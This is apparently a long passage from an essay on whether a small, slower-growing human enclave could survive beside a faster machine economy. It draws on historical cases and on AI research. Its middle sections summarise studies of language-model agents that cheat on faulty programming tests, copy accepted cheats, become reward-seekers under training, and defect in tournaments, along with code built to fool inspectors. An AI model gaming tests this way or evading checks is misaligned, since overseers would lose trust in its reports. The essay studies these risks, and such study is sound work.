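Japan's isolation lasted much longer, for more than two centuries. In the 1630s its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, expelled the Portuguese and made it a capital crime for Japanese people to leave the country and return. They let the Dutch trade from a small artificial island at Nagasaki and kept limited contact with China, Korea and a few other neighbours. Japan had large armies with firearms when the isolation began, and Europe was months away by sail.

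The shoguns knew from Dutch merchants' regular reports that the outside world was changing. In 1842 the government softened its orders to fire on foreign ships after learning that Britain was defeating China. But Japan had no navy that could stop a modern fleet. In July 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded relations. He returned with a larger squadron the next year, and Japan agreed to open two ports. Treaties signed in 1858 fixed its tariffs and let foreign consuls try their own citizens on Japanese soil.

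Japan then gave up much of what isolation had protected. A new government took power in 1868, abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class. When some samurai rebelled in 1877, a largely conscript army defeated them. Japan kept its language, its imperial house and its independence. By 1911 it had also recovered control of its courts and tariffs, defeated China and Russia, and annexed Korea. A samurai of 1850 might have said that his Japan had not survived, but a farmer's daughter who could now go to school might have disagreed.

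Trying to match a stronger neighbour worked better for Japan than for the Cherokee. Japan had about 30 million people and lay an ocean away from the Americans, who wanted ports and coal more than farmland. It also had time to catch up. Its navy destroyed most of a Russian fleet in 1905, 52 years after Perry arrived. A country that fell behind a faster-growing machine economy might have less time.

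### How often states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal says a state has died when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared about every three years between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

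If about 65 states existed at a time, each had roughly a 1 in 200 chance of disappearing in any year. At that rate, about 60% would survive a century and fewer than 1% would survive a thousand years. Fazal used an expanded list of states, but Butcher and Griffiths later counted many more states, so the true number of deaths was probably higher.

States between two rivals were especially likely to die, since each rival may seize the land between them for fear that the other will. Austria, Prussia and Russia, for example, divided Poland among themselves. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, so an enclave's location and its neighbours' quarrels might matter more than the size of its army. Trade did not provide much protection either. African and Asian states that had signed commercial deals with Britain or France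 were more likely to die than states in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted British or French embassies. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but opened no diplomatic missions there, and it later annexed all three. The embassies may have helped states survive, or the great powers may have sent them mainly to states they had no plans to conquer.

After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States supported and governments wrote into the UN Charter. She also points to the horrors of the Second World War, fear of nuclear weapons, the balance between two superpowers, and trade that let countries buy resources they might once have conquered. These all arose within a few decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

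The norm has also protected whole states better than parts of their territory. In *Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945*, Altman (2020) found that attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. An enclave could lose its outer habitats one at a time, with no single loss large enough to bring its allies into a war.

Observers disagree about how strong the norm against conquest is now. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it highly resilient, while Fazal's essay *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025) described it as crumbling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The disagreement is partly about what to count as evidence. Most borders have held, but if Russia keeps the land it seized, other governments may decide that conquest is worthwhile.

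About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later returned, and Fazal names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of revival. Poland returned after 123 years because people who still thought of themselves as Poles were there to rebuild it. An enclave could recover this way only if its conquerors left its people alive and failed to convert them.

### How the Amish stay Amish

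The Amish, Christians who limit their use of modern technology, have no army and refuse to fight. Yet Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them live in North America, 32% more than in 2017. The population doubles about every 20 years. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of young people join the church as adults. A family with five children therefore keeps about four in the church, while the Quiverfull family described earlier had eight children and kept fewer than two. The Amish could lose more than half of their children and still replace themselves.

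They owe part of this success to legal exemptions. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but three fathers kept theirs at home after the eighth grade, and a court fined each man five dollars. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It accepted evidence that high school would draw teenagers away and might destroy the community, and that Amish children grew up to be law-abiding and self-supporting without the extra schooling. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. His objection applies to any enclave that tries to prevent conversion, because shielding children from outside influences also makes it harder for them to choose another life.

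In 1961 the tax authorities seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay Social Security tax. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people in 1965, provided they gave up the benefits and their church looked after its own members. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to an Amish employer, but Congress changed the law to cover such cases in 1988. This small community obtained these exemptions partly because it asked for little money and paid most of its other taxes.

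To survive, a tolerated community also had to keep up its numbers. The Shakers, another American religious group, owned good land and sold well-made furniture, but they were celibate and had to recruit every new generation. Their membership fell from several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century to a handful today. In Europe, the Amish ceased to exist as a separate group when their last congregation merged with a Mennonite one in 1937.

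The Amish are an odd model for a slow-growing enclave, because they are outgrowing their neighbours. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would outnumber the current US population in a little under 200 years. Long before that, other Americans might become less willing to excuse them from taxes or military service. The Amish also live in a country defended by other people's soldiers, so their history is weak evidence about whether pacifists could survive alone.

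### Two islands under one law

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel, a forested island about ten kilometres wide in the Andaman Sea. The Indian government estimates their population at about 50, and they usually drive visitors away. *The Andaman and Nicobar Islands (Protection of Aboriginal Tribes) Regulation, 1956* protects them by allowing officials to close tribal land to anyone without a pass. The original penalty for entering was up to a year in prison, a fine of 1,000 rupees, or both.

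Arab News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* describes a policy of "eyes on, hands off" and an exclusion zone that extends five kilometres out to sea around the tribe's island. In 2018 the islanders killed an American missionary who had evaded the patrols. In 2025 another American landed for five minutes, hoping to become a YouTube star, and was arrested and jailed for 25 days. Disease is probably a greater danger to the islanders than anything either man planned. After outsiders settled elsewhere in the Andamans, the population of the Great Andamanese peoples fell by as much as 99%.

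Anstice Justin, an anthropologist who took part in official visits to North Sentinel until 2004, thinks that carefully regulated meetings might now help, because officials could warn the islanders about intruders. The campaign group Survival International replies that the Sentinelese have made clear they do not want contact. An enclave's guardians could face the same choice between respecting its isolation and warning its people about a danger.

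Great Nicobar is much further south, but a 1957 notice reserved both islands under the same regulation. It is home to the Nicobarese and to the Shompen, hunter-gatherers who mostly avoid outsiders, but it lies close to the Malacca Strait. According to The Indian Express' *As NGT clears Great Nicobar project, a look at its strategic importance*, some 94,000 ships pass through the strait each year, carrying about 30% of the world's traded goods. The Indian government wants to build a port, an airport, a power plant and a town on the island.

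About half of the 166 square kilometres needed for India's Great Nicobar project overlaps the tribal reserve. The Indian Express' *After Rahul’s ‘gravest crime’ attack on Nicobar project, Centre claims no relocation* reports that the government has promised not to move the Shompen or the Nicobarese. But Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked with the islands' tribes for decades, says in Mongabay's *India’s isolated island tribes need autonomy to survive rising threats, says scholar* (2026) that the project covers Shompen homes and foraging grounds without their consent. Hindustan Times' *No final forest nod for Great Nicobar project, govt tells RS* reports that the local tribal council withdrew its approval, citing misleading information.

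The regulation always allowed for this, since it lets officials redraw a reserve's limits and allot unoccupied land to outsiders "in the public interest". India's environmental tribunal cleared the project in February 2026, citing its strategic importance. In October, according to Hindustan Times' *Great Nicobar project* (2026), the Supreme Court stressed the constitutional significance of protecting the tribes' culture and told the Calcutta High Court to speed up its review. The value of the land is the most likely reason one reserve is closed to almost everybody while the other may get a port, though the islands differ in other ways, including size and the presence of mainland settlers.

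Brazil's government has similarly acted to protect a weaker neighbour. In June and July 2026 its agents spent 60 days marking the borders of a 411,000-hectare territory for the Kawahiva, an isolated people in the Amazon. The process was slow, as the title of Mongabay's *Brazil marks borders for isolated Indigenous group in the Amazon after decades* (2026) indicates, and land can lose much of its forest before officials settle its border.

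### Working horses and fenced mammals

Animals cannot sign treaties or own land, so they are a test case for a weaker party that depends entirely on usefulness or goodwill. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules on its farms around 1915. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, about 3 million remained, a fall of nearly 90%. The decline averaged only about 5% a year, so owners could have achieved most of it by breeding fewer foals, although they also sent many animals to slaughter. The country now has six or seven million horses, mainly because people enjoy riding, racing and owning them. That is far fewer than when people needed the animals for work, and owners still decide which horses breed.

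Settlers had little use for Australia's small mammals, but the cats and foxes they introduced killed off many of them. More than 30 native mammal species have died out since the British arrived in 1788, and these predators caused many of the losses. The burrowing bettong, a rabbit-sized relative of the kangaroo, disappeared from the mainland but survived on a few islands that cats and foxes had not reached. Conservationists have since built fenced reserves and moved animals to other islands. By 2018 Australia had 17 fenced areas and 101 islands free of both predators, which together protected 38 threatened kinds of mammal.

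A small breach can undo this protection. In 1987 predators, possibly a single fox, wiped out one of the last two wild mainland colonies of the mala, a small wallaby, and a fire destroyed the other in 1991. Safety also changes the animals. Conservationists moved northern quolls, cat-sized marsupial predators, to an island without dingoes or cats. After 13 generations the quolls no longer avoided signs of either, and dingoes killed many of those that researchers returned to the mainland. An enclave with reliable guardians might likewise raise people who could not cope if the guardians failed.

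### Did a stronger party save them?

The table compares the cases on four things that might explain what happened to them.

| Case | Value of the land to neighbours | Outside restraint | Usefulness to neighbours | Loss of members | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous nations in the US | High | Weak | Low once settlers wanted land more than trade | Heavy, from disease, war and forced schooling | Lost about 94% of their land |
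| Japan, 1639–1853 | Low until ships needed its ports | Little | Some trade | Very low | Isolation ended, state survived |
| North American Amish | Moderate, and they pay the market price | Strong | Moderate | At most 15% of the young | Growing |
| Sentinelese | Low | Strong since 1956 | None | None known | Surviving, in very small numbers |
| Shompen | High because of the port plan | In dispute | None | Little known | Undecided |
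| US working horses | They held none | Little | High, then very low | Does not apply | Fell by nearly 90% |
| Australian mammals in reserves | Mostly low | Strong | Little | Does not apply | Surviving in small areas |

Low land value and strong restraint tend to appear together because people find it easy to protect land they do not want, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Amish are a partial exception, since they live on good farmland, but they buy it like anyone else and their neighbours lose little by tolerating them.

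Being useful to a stronger neighbour protected people's lives better than their self-rule. Britain and the Netherlands eliminated many of the Asian states on Butcher and Griffiths' list, but they wanted the inhabitants as workers and taxpayers, and those populations mostly survived under foreign rule. In North America, settlers wanted the land, and the inhabitants were in the way. A machine economy that needed neither human labour nor human taxes would lack even the reason that colonial rulers in Asia had for keeping people alive.

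Toleration or protection by a stronger party explains the survival of the Amish, the Kawahiva and the fenced mammals well, and that of small states since 1945 to the extent that the norm against conquest protected them. It explains much less about earlier periods. North Sentinel had no legal protection until the 1950s, by which time its people had lived there for thousands of years. They survived because the island was remote, had little that outsiders wanted and was dangerous to land on. Tokugawa Japan had distance and its own armies to protect it. Ethiopia used modern rifles it had bought to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896, though Italy returned and occupied the country 40 years later.

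The claim also leaves out communities that stronger parties promised to protect and then abandoned. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Indigenous nations and broke many of them. Protectors kept their promises most reliably when doing so required little sacrifice. It would be fairer to say that very weak communities lasted when nobody strong wanted what they had, or when somebody strong was willing to stop those who did. They also needed enough of their children to stay in the community.

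### How machines would differ from human neighbours

Stronger human neighbours often shared moral ideas with the people they threatened. The judges in *Yoder* already believed in religious freedom and parents' authority over their children, and could imagine wanting both for themselves. Officials who patrol North Sentinel know what it is like to fear for their families. Such sympathy did not protect the Cherokee, but their defenders could at least appeal to it. An AI with unfamiliar values might not respond to the same arguments.

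The gap in ability between these communities and their neighbours was also smaller than the gap between people and a very capable AI would be. Indigenous fighters used guns within a few years of first seeing them, and Japan learned to build steam warships. People could understand what their opponents wanted and sometimes outwit them. The gap between bettongs and people is probably a closer match. Humans have protected bettongs at little expense, which is encouraging, but the bettongs have no say in where they are fenced.

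Other differences make the record look too pessimistic as a guide to the enclave's chances. Europeans carried diseases that killed a large share of the people they met, often before any fighting, and machines would not spread such diseases by accident. Settlers also needed farmland because they ate the same kinds of food as the people they displaced. Machines would compete for energy and materials instead, and might find most of what they needed on lifeless worlds.

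These protections have all lasted less than one long human lifetime. The norm against conquest has held, imperfectly, for about 80 years, North Sentinel's legal protection for about 70, and the *Yoder* exemption for 54. In each case, a government provided the protection, and its voters or leaders could change their minds.

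## Experiments with competing AI agents

No experiment has tested an enclave beside a faster-growing machine economy. But researchers have made AI agents compete, cooperate and bargain, and the results bear on three narrower claims: that selection favours ruthless agents, that good conduct breaks down when agents mix, and that the weaker side loses out in conversation and trade.

### Tournaments between language models

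*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports on seven tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. These payoffs match the earlier example of neighbours at different stars, so cooperating again makes sense only if the next round is worth at least half as much as the present one.

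Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each kind. Ten kinds were classic strategies written as ordinary code, and the other two were language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. Every agent played every other. The models received the history of the match, the probability that it would end after each round, and instructions to score as many points as possible. Between phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The table gives results for the more advanced pair of models.

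| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI model's cooperation rate | Copies in the fifth phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | Gemini 2, OpenAI 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | Gemini 16, OpenAI 0 |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the next round is worth only a quarter as much as the current one, so defecting makes sense. Gemini defected almost every time and took over most of the population, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating and died out. The only other survivor was a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent.

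By the last phase, the winners were scoring poorly because nearly every match was between two defectors, who earned about 1 point a round. Two cooperators would have earned 3. Cooperators in the tournament could not move away and deal only with each other, but an enclave light years from its neighbours could, and it would gain from doing so as long as the neighbours stayed away.

The same Gemini model cooperated 92% of the time in a tournament where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Its opponents were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a strategy that calculated its moves, and an agent that moved at random. How often the Gemini model cooperated depended on how long the match was likely to last, which fits the earlier argument that distant neighbours would be most tempted to cheat while they were growing fast.

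The models were small and are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main condition only once. They squared each strategy's relative score to speed up selection, so a strategy that scored 10% above average grew by 21%. But rounding to whole agents slowed it. A strategy with two copies stayed at two unless it scored more than about 12% above average or 13% below it, which may be why no population changed in the 25% tournament with these models.

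A bigger limitation for judging an enclave's chances is that no agent could seize what another held or use its winnings to become stronger. The design made agents equally powerful, which is one of Millidge's conditions for cooperative values to evolve. The tournaments therefore show when models cheat their equals, but not how they would treat a much weaker neighbour.

### What training selects for

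The tournaments changed how many copies of each model there were, whereas reinforcement learning changes the models themselves. A developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that this process obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For a trait that can be read off a model's answers, the change in its average level after one training step is

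ΔT = Cov(w, s)

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and *w* is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. Flattery rises from 50% to 55%, even if the developer rewarded something else that merely tended to go with it.

To test this, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. But when at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Training had reinforced following suggestions because it brought more reward than guessing.

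Kindness could spread in the same way in a rival economy if it happened to correlate with productivity, and would become less common if it correlated with waste. The equation applies in both cases but doesn't show which is more likely.

Variety in training may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. If there are 100 training tasks of each of 100 kinds, a habit that helps with only one kind gets 100 chances to grow stronger, while seeking reward gets 10,000. In the toy model, even a strategy that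 is very rare at first can dominate if the training is varied enough.

This argument suggests that a galaxy-spanning economy would produce many reward-seekers, because it would contain an enormous variety of work. They would be easier to bargain with than locusts, because an enclave could offer them rewards. But a reward-seeking guardian might change sides if an outsider offered more.

The evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from successive stages of training and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find this effect.

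People who control training can also select for better traits. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model that OpenAI trained partly on realistic conversations that tested truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. These conversations made up a small share of its training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, and later harmful training did less to erode the new traits. An enclave could train its own guardian AIs this way, but would have no such influence over its rivals' training.

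*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models how much depends on who gives the rewards. Copies of an AI inherit a tendency to choose one of two objectives, for example finishing a job or stopping to ask permission. Each generation, the environment rewards one choice, and copies that made the other leave no successors. Suppose humans reward finishing 70% of the time. A lineage in which a fraction *f* of copies finish the job has a long-run growth rate that depends on

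0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

which is highest when *f* is 0.7. A lineage that always finished would die out the first time humans wanted it to ask. If machines did the rewarding and cared only about finished jobs, the cautious lineage would lose 30% of its numbers each generation relative to one that always finished. After 20 generations, it would have less than a thousandth as many copies. An AI that people had made careful could therefore lose its care quite quickly in an economy without human customers.

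### How cheating spreads

An enclave's guardians would have to read outsiders' messages, inspect their work and perhaps run joint projects with them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what agents pick up from this kind of contact in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so every correct program failed. The rules prohibited agents from tailoring their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not finish. A cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

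When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and that a rejection removes the permission but leaves the method available to copy.

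Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, none of it marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Except around the planted cheater, Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours, so this gap alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating. But the gap was even larger in the experiments that put a cheat in only some records.

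A guardian that works closely with outsiders might similarly adopt methods that the enclave forbids, even if the enclave's own inspectors have already condemned them. Warnings would help. In the networks, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they posted warnings. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it. The enclave would need to warn its guardians about a bad practice before any official body approved it.

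Replacing the agents might work even better. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. Exposure had temporarily changed how an agent behaved without changing the underlying model. An enclave could end each guardian's session after the guardian dealt with outsiders and start another from a saved state, much like the police force Shulman imagined. This would not help if the enclave used records of those dealings to train its next generation of guardians.

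Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan in which Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, cheated 0.8% of the time. Even at that rate, a guardian that had 100 separate opportunities to cheat would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The choice of model would matter a great deal, but an enclave would still need a way to survive some cheating.

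### Bargaining between unequal agents

Human sellers with no other buyers and little time usually have to accept a low price. Language models have been much less sensitive to these pressures. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave one side either a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, or a poor alternative and a deadline. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and buyers in a strong position opened with very low ones. Models tended to concede more when their bargaining position was strong than when it was weak.

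In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told AI agents what the other side in a negotiation wanted most. The agents understood this early on but did not reliably get better deals, because they often gave the other side what it valued without asking for something in return. The opening offers largely determined the agreement.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts, with each side holding private information. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Avoiding bad contracts may be the more important skill for an enclave, because one bad sale could lose it something it can never buy back. People negotiating for themselves against a far more capable AI could make such a sale, but they might avoid it if an equally capable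 AI negotiated for them.

Negotiating skill would not make up for a weak position, though. Suppose the rival can produce 90 units alone, the enclave 5, and the two together 100. If they split the gain of 5 evenly, the enclave gets 7.5. Now suppose the rival could seize the enclave's 5 units by using up 1 of its own. Without a deal, the rival could then have 94 and the enclave nothing. An equal split of the remaining gain of 6 gives the enclave 3, even if its negotiators are as good as the rival's and nobody attacks. Current models might not use this threat when they bargain, but developers have good reason to fix that weakness, so it would be reckless for the enclave to rely on it.

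### Persuading the enclave's people

The rival could also talk directly to the enclave's inhabitants. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations.

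A rival could therefore send the same well-trained persuader to everyone, without needing a detailed file on each citizen. The persuader might work partly by making claims that people could not check quickly. The enclave's own AI could check and answer those claims, but the inhabitants would then depend on that AI for much of what they believed about the outside world, which would be dangerous if it became unreliable.

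But these experiments measured changes of opinion among people who had agreed to a conversation. Changing someone's view of a policy is much easier than persuading her to give up her religion or her children's upbringing, and people in an enclave could refuse to talk at all. On the other hand, a neighbour would have centuries to try, and people who grew up hearing its arguments might not regard it as an outsider.

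### From present models to a rival economy

The mathematics in these studies is a better guide to future AI than the behaviour of the models. The Price equation would apply to machines not yet designed, and the value of future dealings would affect any agent that maximises its score. Today's models already differ in how far they trust strangers, copy their teammates or use their leverage, and this behaviour could change with the next release.

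Current models also learned from large amounts of human writing, which Vaid suggests is one reason they respond to a group's approval as people do. Machines that had learned mainly from other machines for thousands of generations might not be influenced by what the machines around them approved of. They would then be less likely to copy bad behaviour from each other, but also less likely to respond when honest agents objected.

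None of the agents owned territory, grew richer from one year to the next or had to decide whether a small neighbour was worth attacking. Researchers could build a closer test with existing tools by giving two groups of agents land and machinery in a simulated world, making one group spend a tenth of its income on something the other did not value, and allowing trade, theft and alliances. By varying the difference in the groups' growth rates and the resources an attack used up, they could find out when the slower-growing group lost its land. But a peaceful result would apply only to the models tested, and the enclave's neighbours would keep changing the models they used.

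## Institutional proposals and the arguments over them

An enclave cannot know what models its neighbours will run in a thousand years, but it might secure an agreement that binds whoever they turn out to be. Philosophers and economists have proposed many such safeguards, which differ mainly in how much they require of the outside world.

### Stopping fitness-maximisers from arising

The most direct plan is to prevent anyone from ever creating a fitness-maximiser. Bostrom rejected it as insufficient, partly because even perfectly copied minds can change as they learn. Some people alive today would also probably copy themselves as often as possible and give up their leisure if it helped. The plan would require them to disappear, and he saw no practical and ethical way to achieve that. He kept prevention only as a supplement, through measures such as a law against building powerful AI with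 goals hostile to human values.

Carlsmith compares the harsher versions to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. These versions could endanger an enclave, because a power that destroyed every possible future rival might count the enclave as one.

### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom's next option lets fitness-maximisers exist but changes what is profitable. A government could ban outsourcing mental functions to mindless modules, but the economy would lose a lot of output. If the government taxed outsourcing instead, people would still outsource where it earned the most, and the revenue could subsidise eudaemonic life. Bostrom did not want to drive out every non-eudaemonic agent. Robots that own property and feel nothing might enlarge the economy so much that eudaemonic agents ended up richer, even with a smaller share of it.

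The tax could be quite small. Suppose fitness-maximisers grow at 10% a year, while eudaemonic agents grow at 8% because they spend 2% of their wealth on music and children. If the eudaemonic agents hold a fraction *x* of all wealth, both groups grow at the same rate when the government takes

tax = x × (10% − 8%)

of the fitness-maximisers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents. The tax is 1% when the eudaemonic agents hold half of all wealth and only 0.02% when they hold a hundredth. Starting late is therefore cheap, but it preserves only the share they still have.

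Bostrom doubted that people who value eudaemonic life would protect it well enough with their own money. Fitness-maximisers might rob them or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Some eudaemonic agents might also change their values, and their numbers would shrink unless as many others converted. And each person might leave the spending to others. If each of a million people values a unit spent on preserving eudaemonic life a thousandth as much as a unit spent on herself, none of them will give anything on her own. But if they all sign a contract to give one unit, each gives up that unit and gets preservation worth 1,000 units to her.

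Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people who care even slightly about a shared goal might move all their spending to it if enough others cared too. Outsiders with only slight goodwill could then fund an enclave very generously, but only if the enclave was among the things they agreed to value.

But an enclave can tax only its own residents. Bostrom expected any local power that paid the subsidy alone to fall behind, so he concluded that only a singleton could make the policy work.

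### One highest authority

Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, modern supporters of world government generally favour gradual reform towards a peaceful federation or a worldwide democracy, without abolishing states. A minimal singleton might forbid conquest and theft, share out unclaimed stars, and otherwise leave people alone. It could subsidise an enclave without falling behind, since it would have no outside competitors.

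Enforcing laws across a galaxy would be difficult. Bostrom suggested giving every colonising machine a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to build only successors that share this desire. Checks on new machines would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

The chance that any one machine defects would have to fall quickly with each generation. If the number of machines doubles each generation while that chance halves, the expected number of defectors stays the same, and sooner or later one will appear. If the chance instead falls to a quarter of its previous value each generation, the expected number of defectors over the whole future is only twice the number expected in the first generation. Bostrom thought a singleton could delay settling space widely until its technology was good enough to keep defection this rare.

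He also saw a long historical trend towards larger political units, which would end in a singleton if it continued. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is less sure. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can support life.

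A singleton could also arise by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could take a country that starts with 15% to perhaps 95%. If the rival economy accelerates this way, the enclave could end up under a singleton with the rival's values.

### Joining the winning side

Bostrom suggested that, even without an existing singleton, some eudaemonic agents might survive a war by binding themselves permanently to the winning coalition. He called this a detour and would rather avoid the war. The winning coalition would be a kind of singleton anyway, but by then many would have died, and the survivors would have spent heavily on weapons and lost years of cooperation. The plan also assumes that nobody uses a doomsday weapon. Even if it works, it saves only those who backed the winner, so an enclave that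 joined one of five equally strong coalitions would have one chance in five.

These proposals depend on whether inspectors can tell a real commitment from a fake one. Assadi gives an example from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks harmless to expert readers but hides a trick. The 2015 contest asked for software that nuclear inspectors could use to confirm that an object was a warhead. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material passed the test. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling warheads that it had kept.

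A mind would be much harder to check than a short program. Some writers expect advanced AIs to prove their commitments by showing each other their code, but Assadi notes that if such AIs resemble present systems, they may learn little more about themselves from their code than we learn about ourselves from our brains.

### Guarantees among many powers

Many independent powers could also promise to defend each other and the enclave, without submitting to a common ruler. This would extend the norm against conquest that has protected small states since 1945.

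Communities on Earth have enforced their own rules. In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best places, and the fishers policed the system themselves. But they had much more reason to enforce their rules than distant powers would have to defend an enclave. A fisher who found someone else in his spot lost that day's catch, while a power fifty light years away would lose almost nothing if somebody conquered the enclave.

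Promises of peace are also hard to rely on. In an example of Assadi's, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by letting the first have 60% of the disputed resources, but the extra resources would make it stronger, and it might soon demand more. An enclave that gave up its comets or outer planets in exchange for peace would run the same risk.

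One remedy is for each side to hand over a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi thinks peace treaties could use it too. Suppose the enclave's star is worth 100 units to a neighbour and an attack would use up 30. A deposit of more than 70 makes even a certain victory unprofitable. Several powers of similar strength could hold each other's deposits, but nobody could keep a deposit safe from an economy that already controlled the rest of the galaxy.

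Bostrom and Shulman have also suggested "treaty bots", robots that former opponents build together to enforce an agreement. One side might sabotage them with a trick like the one that won the programming contest.

Assadi is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world somewhere that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Assadi argues that it is hard to see how to prevent an evolutionary future without a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If at least one of these is necessary,

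P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Assadi does not supply numbers. If the first two probabilities were 60% and 70%, and the last were the 20% implied by the estimate for defence dominance made by the commenter on Carlsmith's talk, the result would be about 8%. For an enclave, this is roughly the chance of having none of the three safeguards, though having one of them would not guarantee its survival.

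### Limits on size and rules made in advance

One way to prevent the galaxy-wide disasters Stone worries about might be to limit how much anyone may own. If setting off vacuum decay took the energy of a thousand stars, a law could bar anyone from owning that many. Stone considers giving one enforcer enough resources to stop anyone who exceeds the limit.

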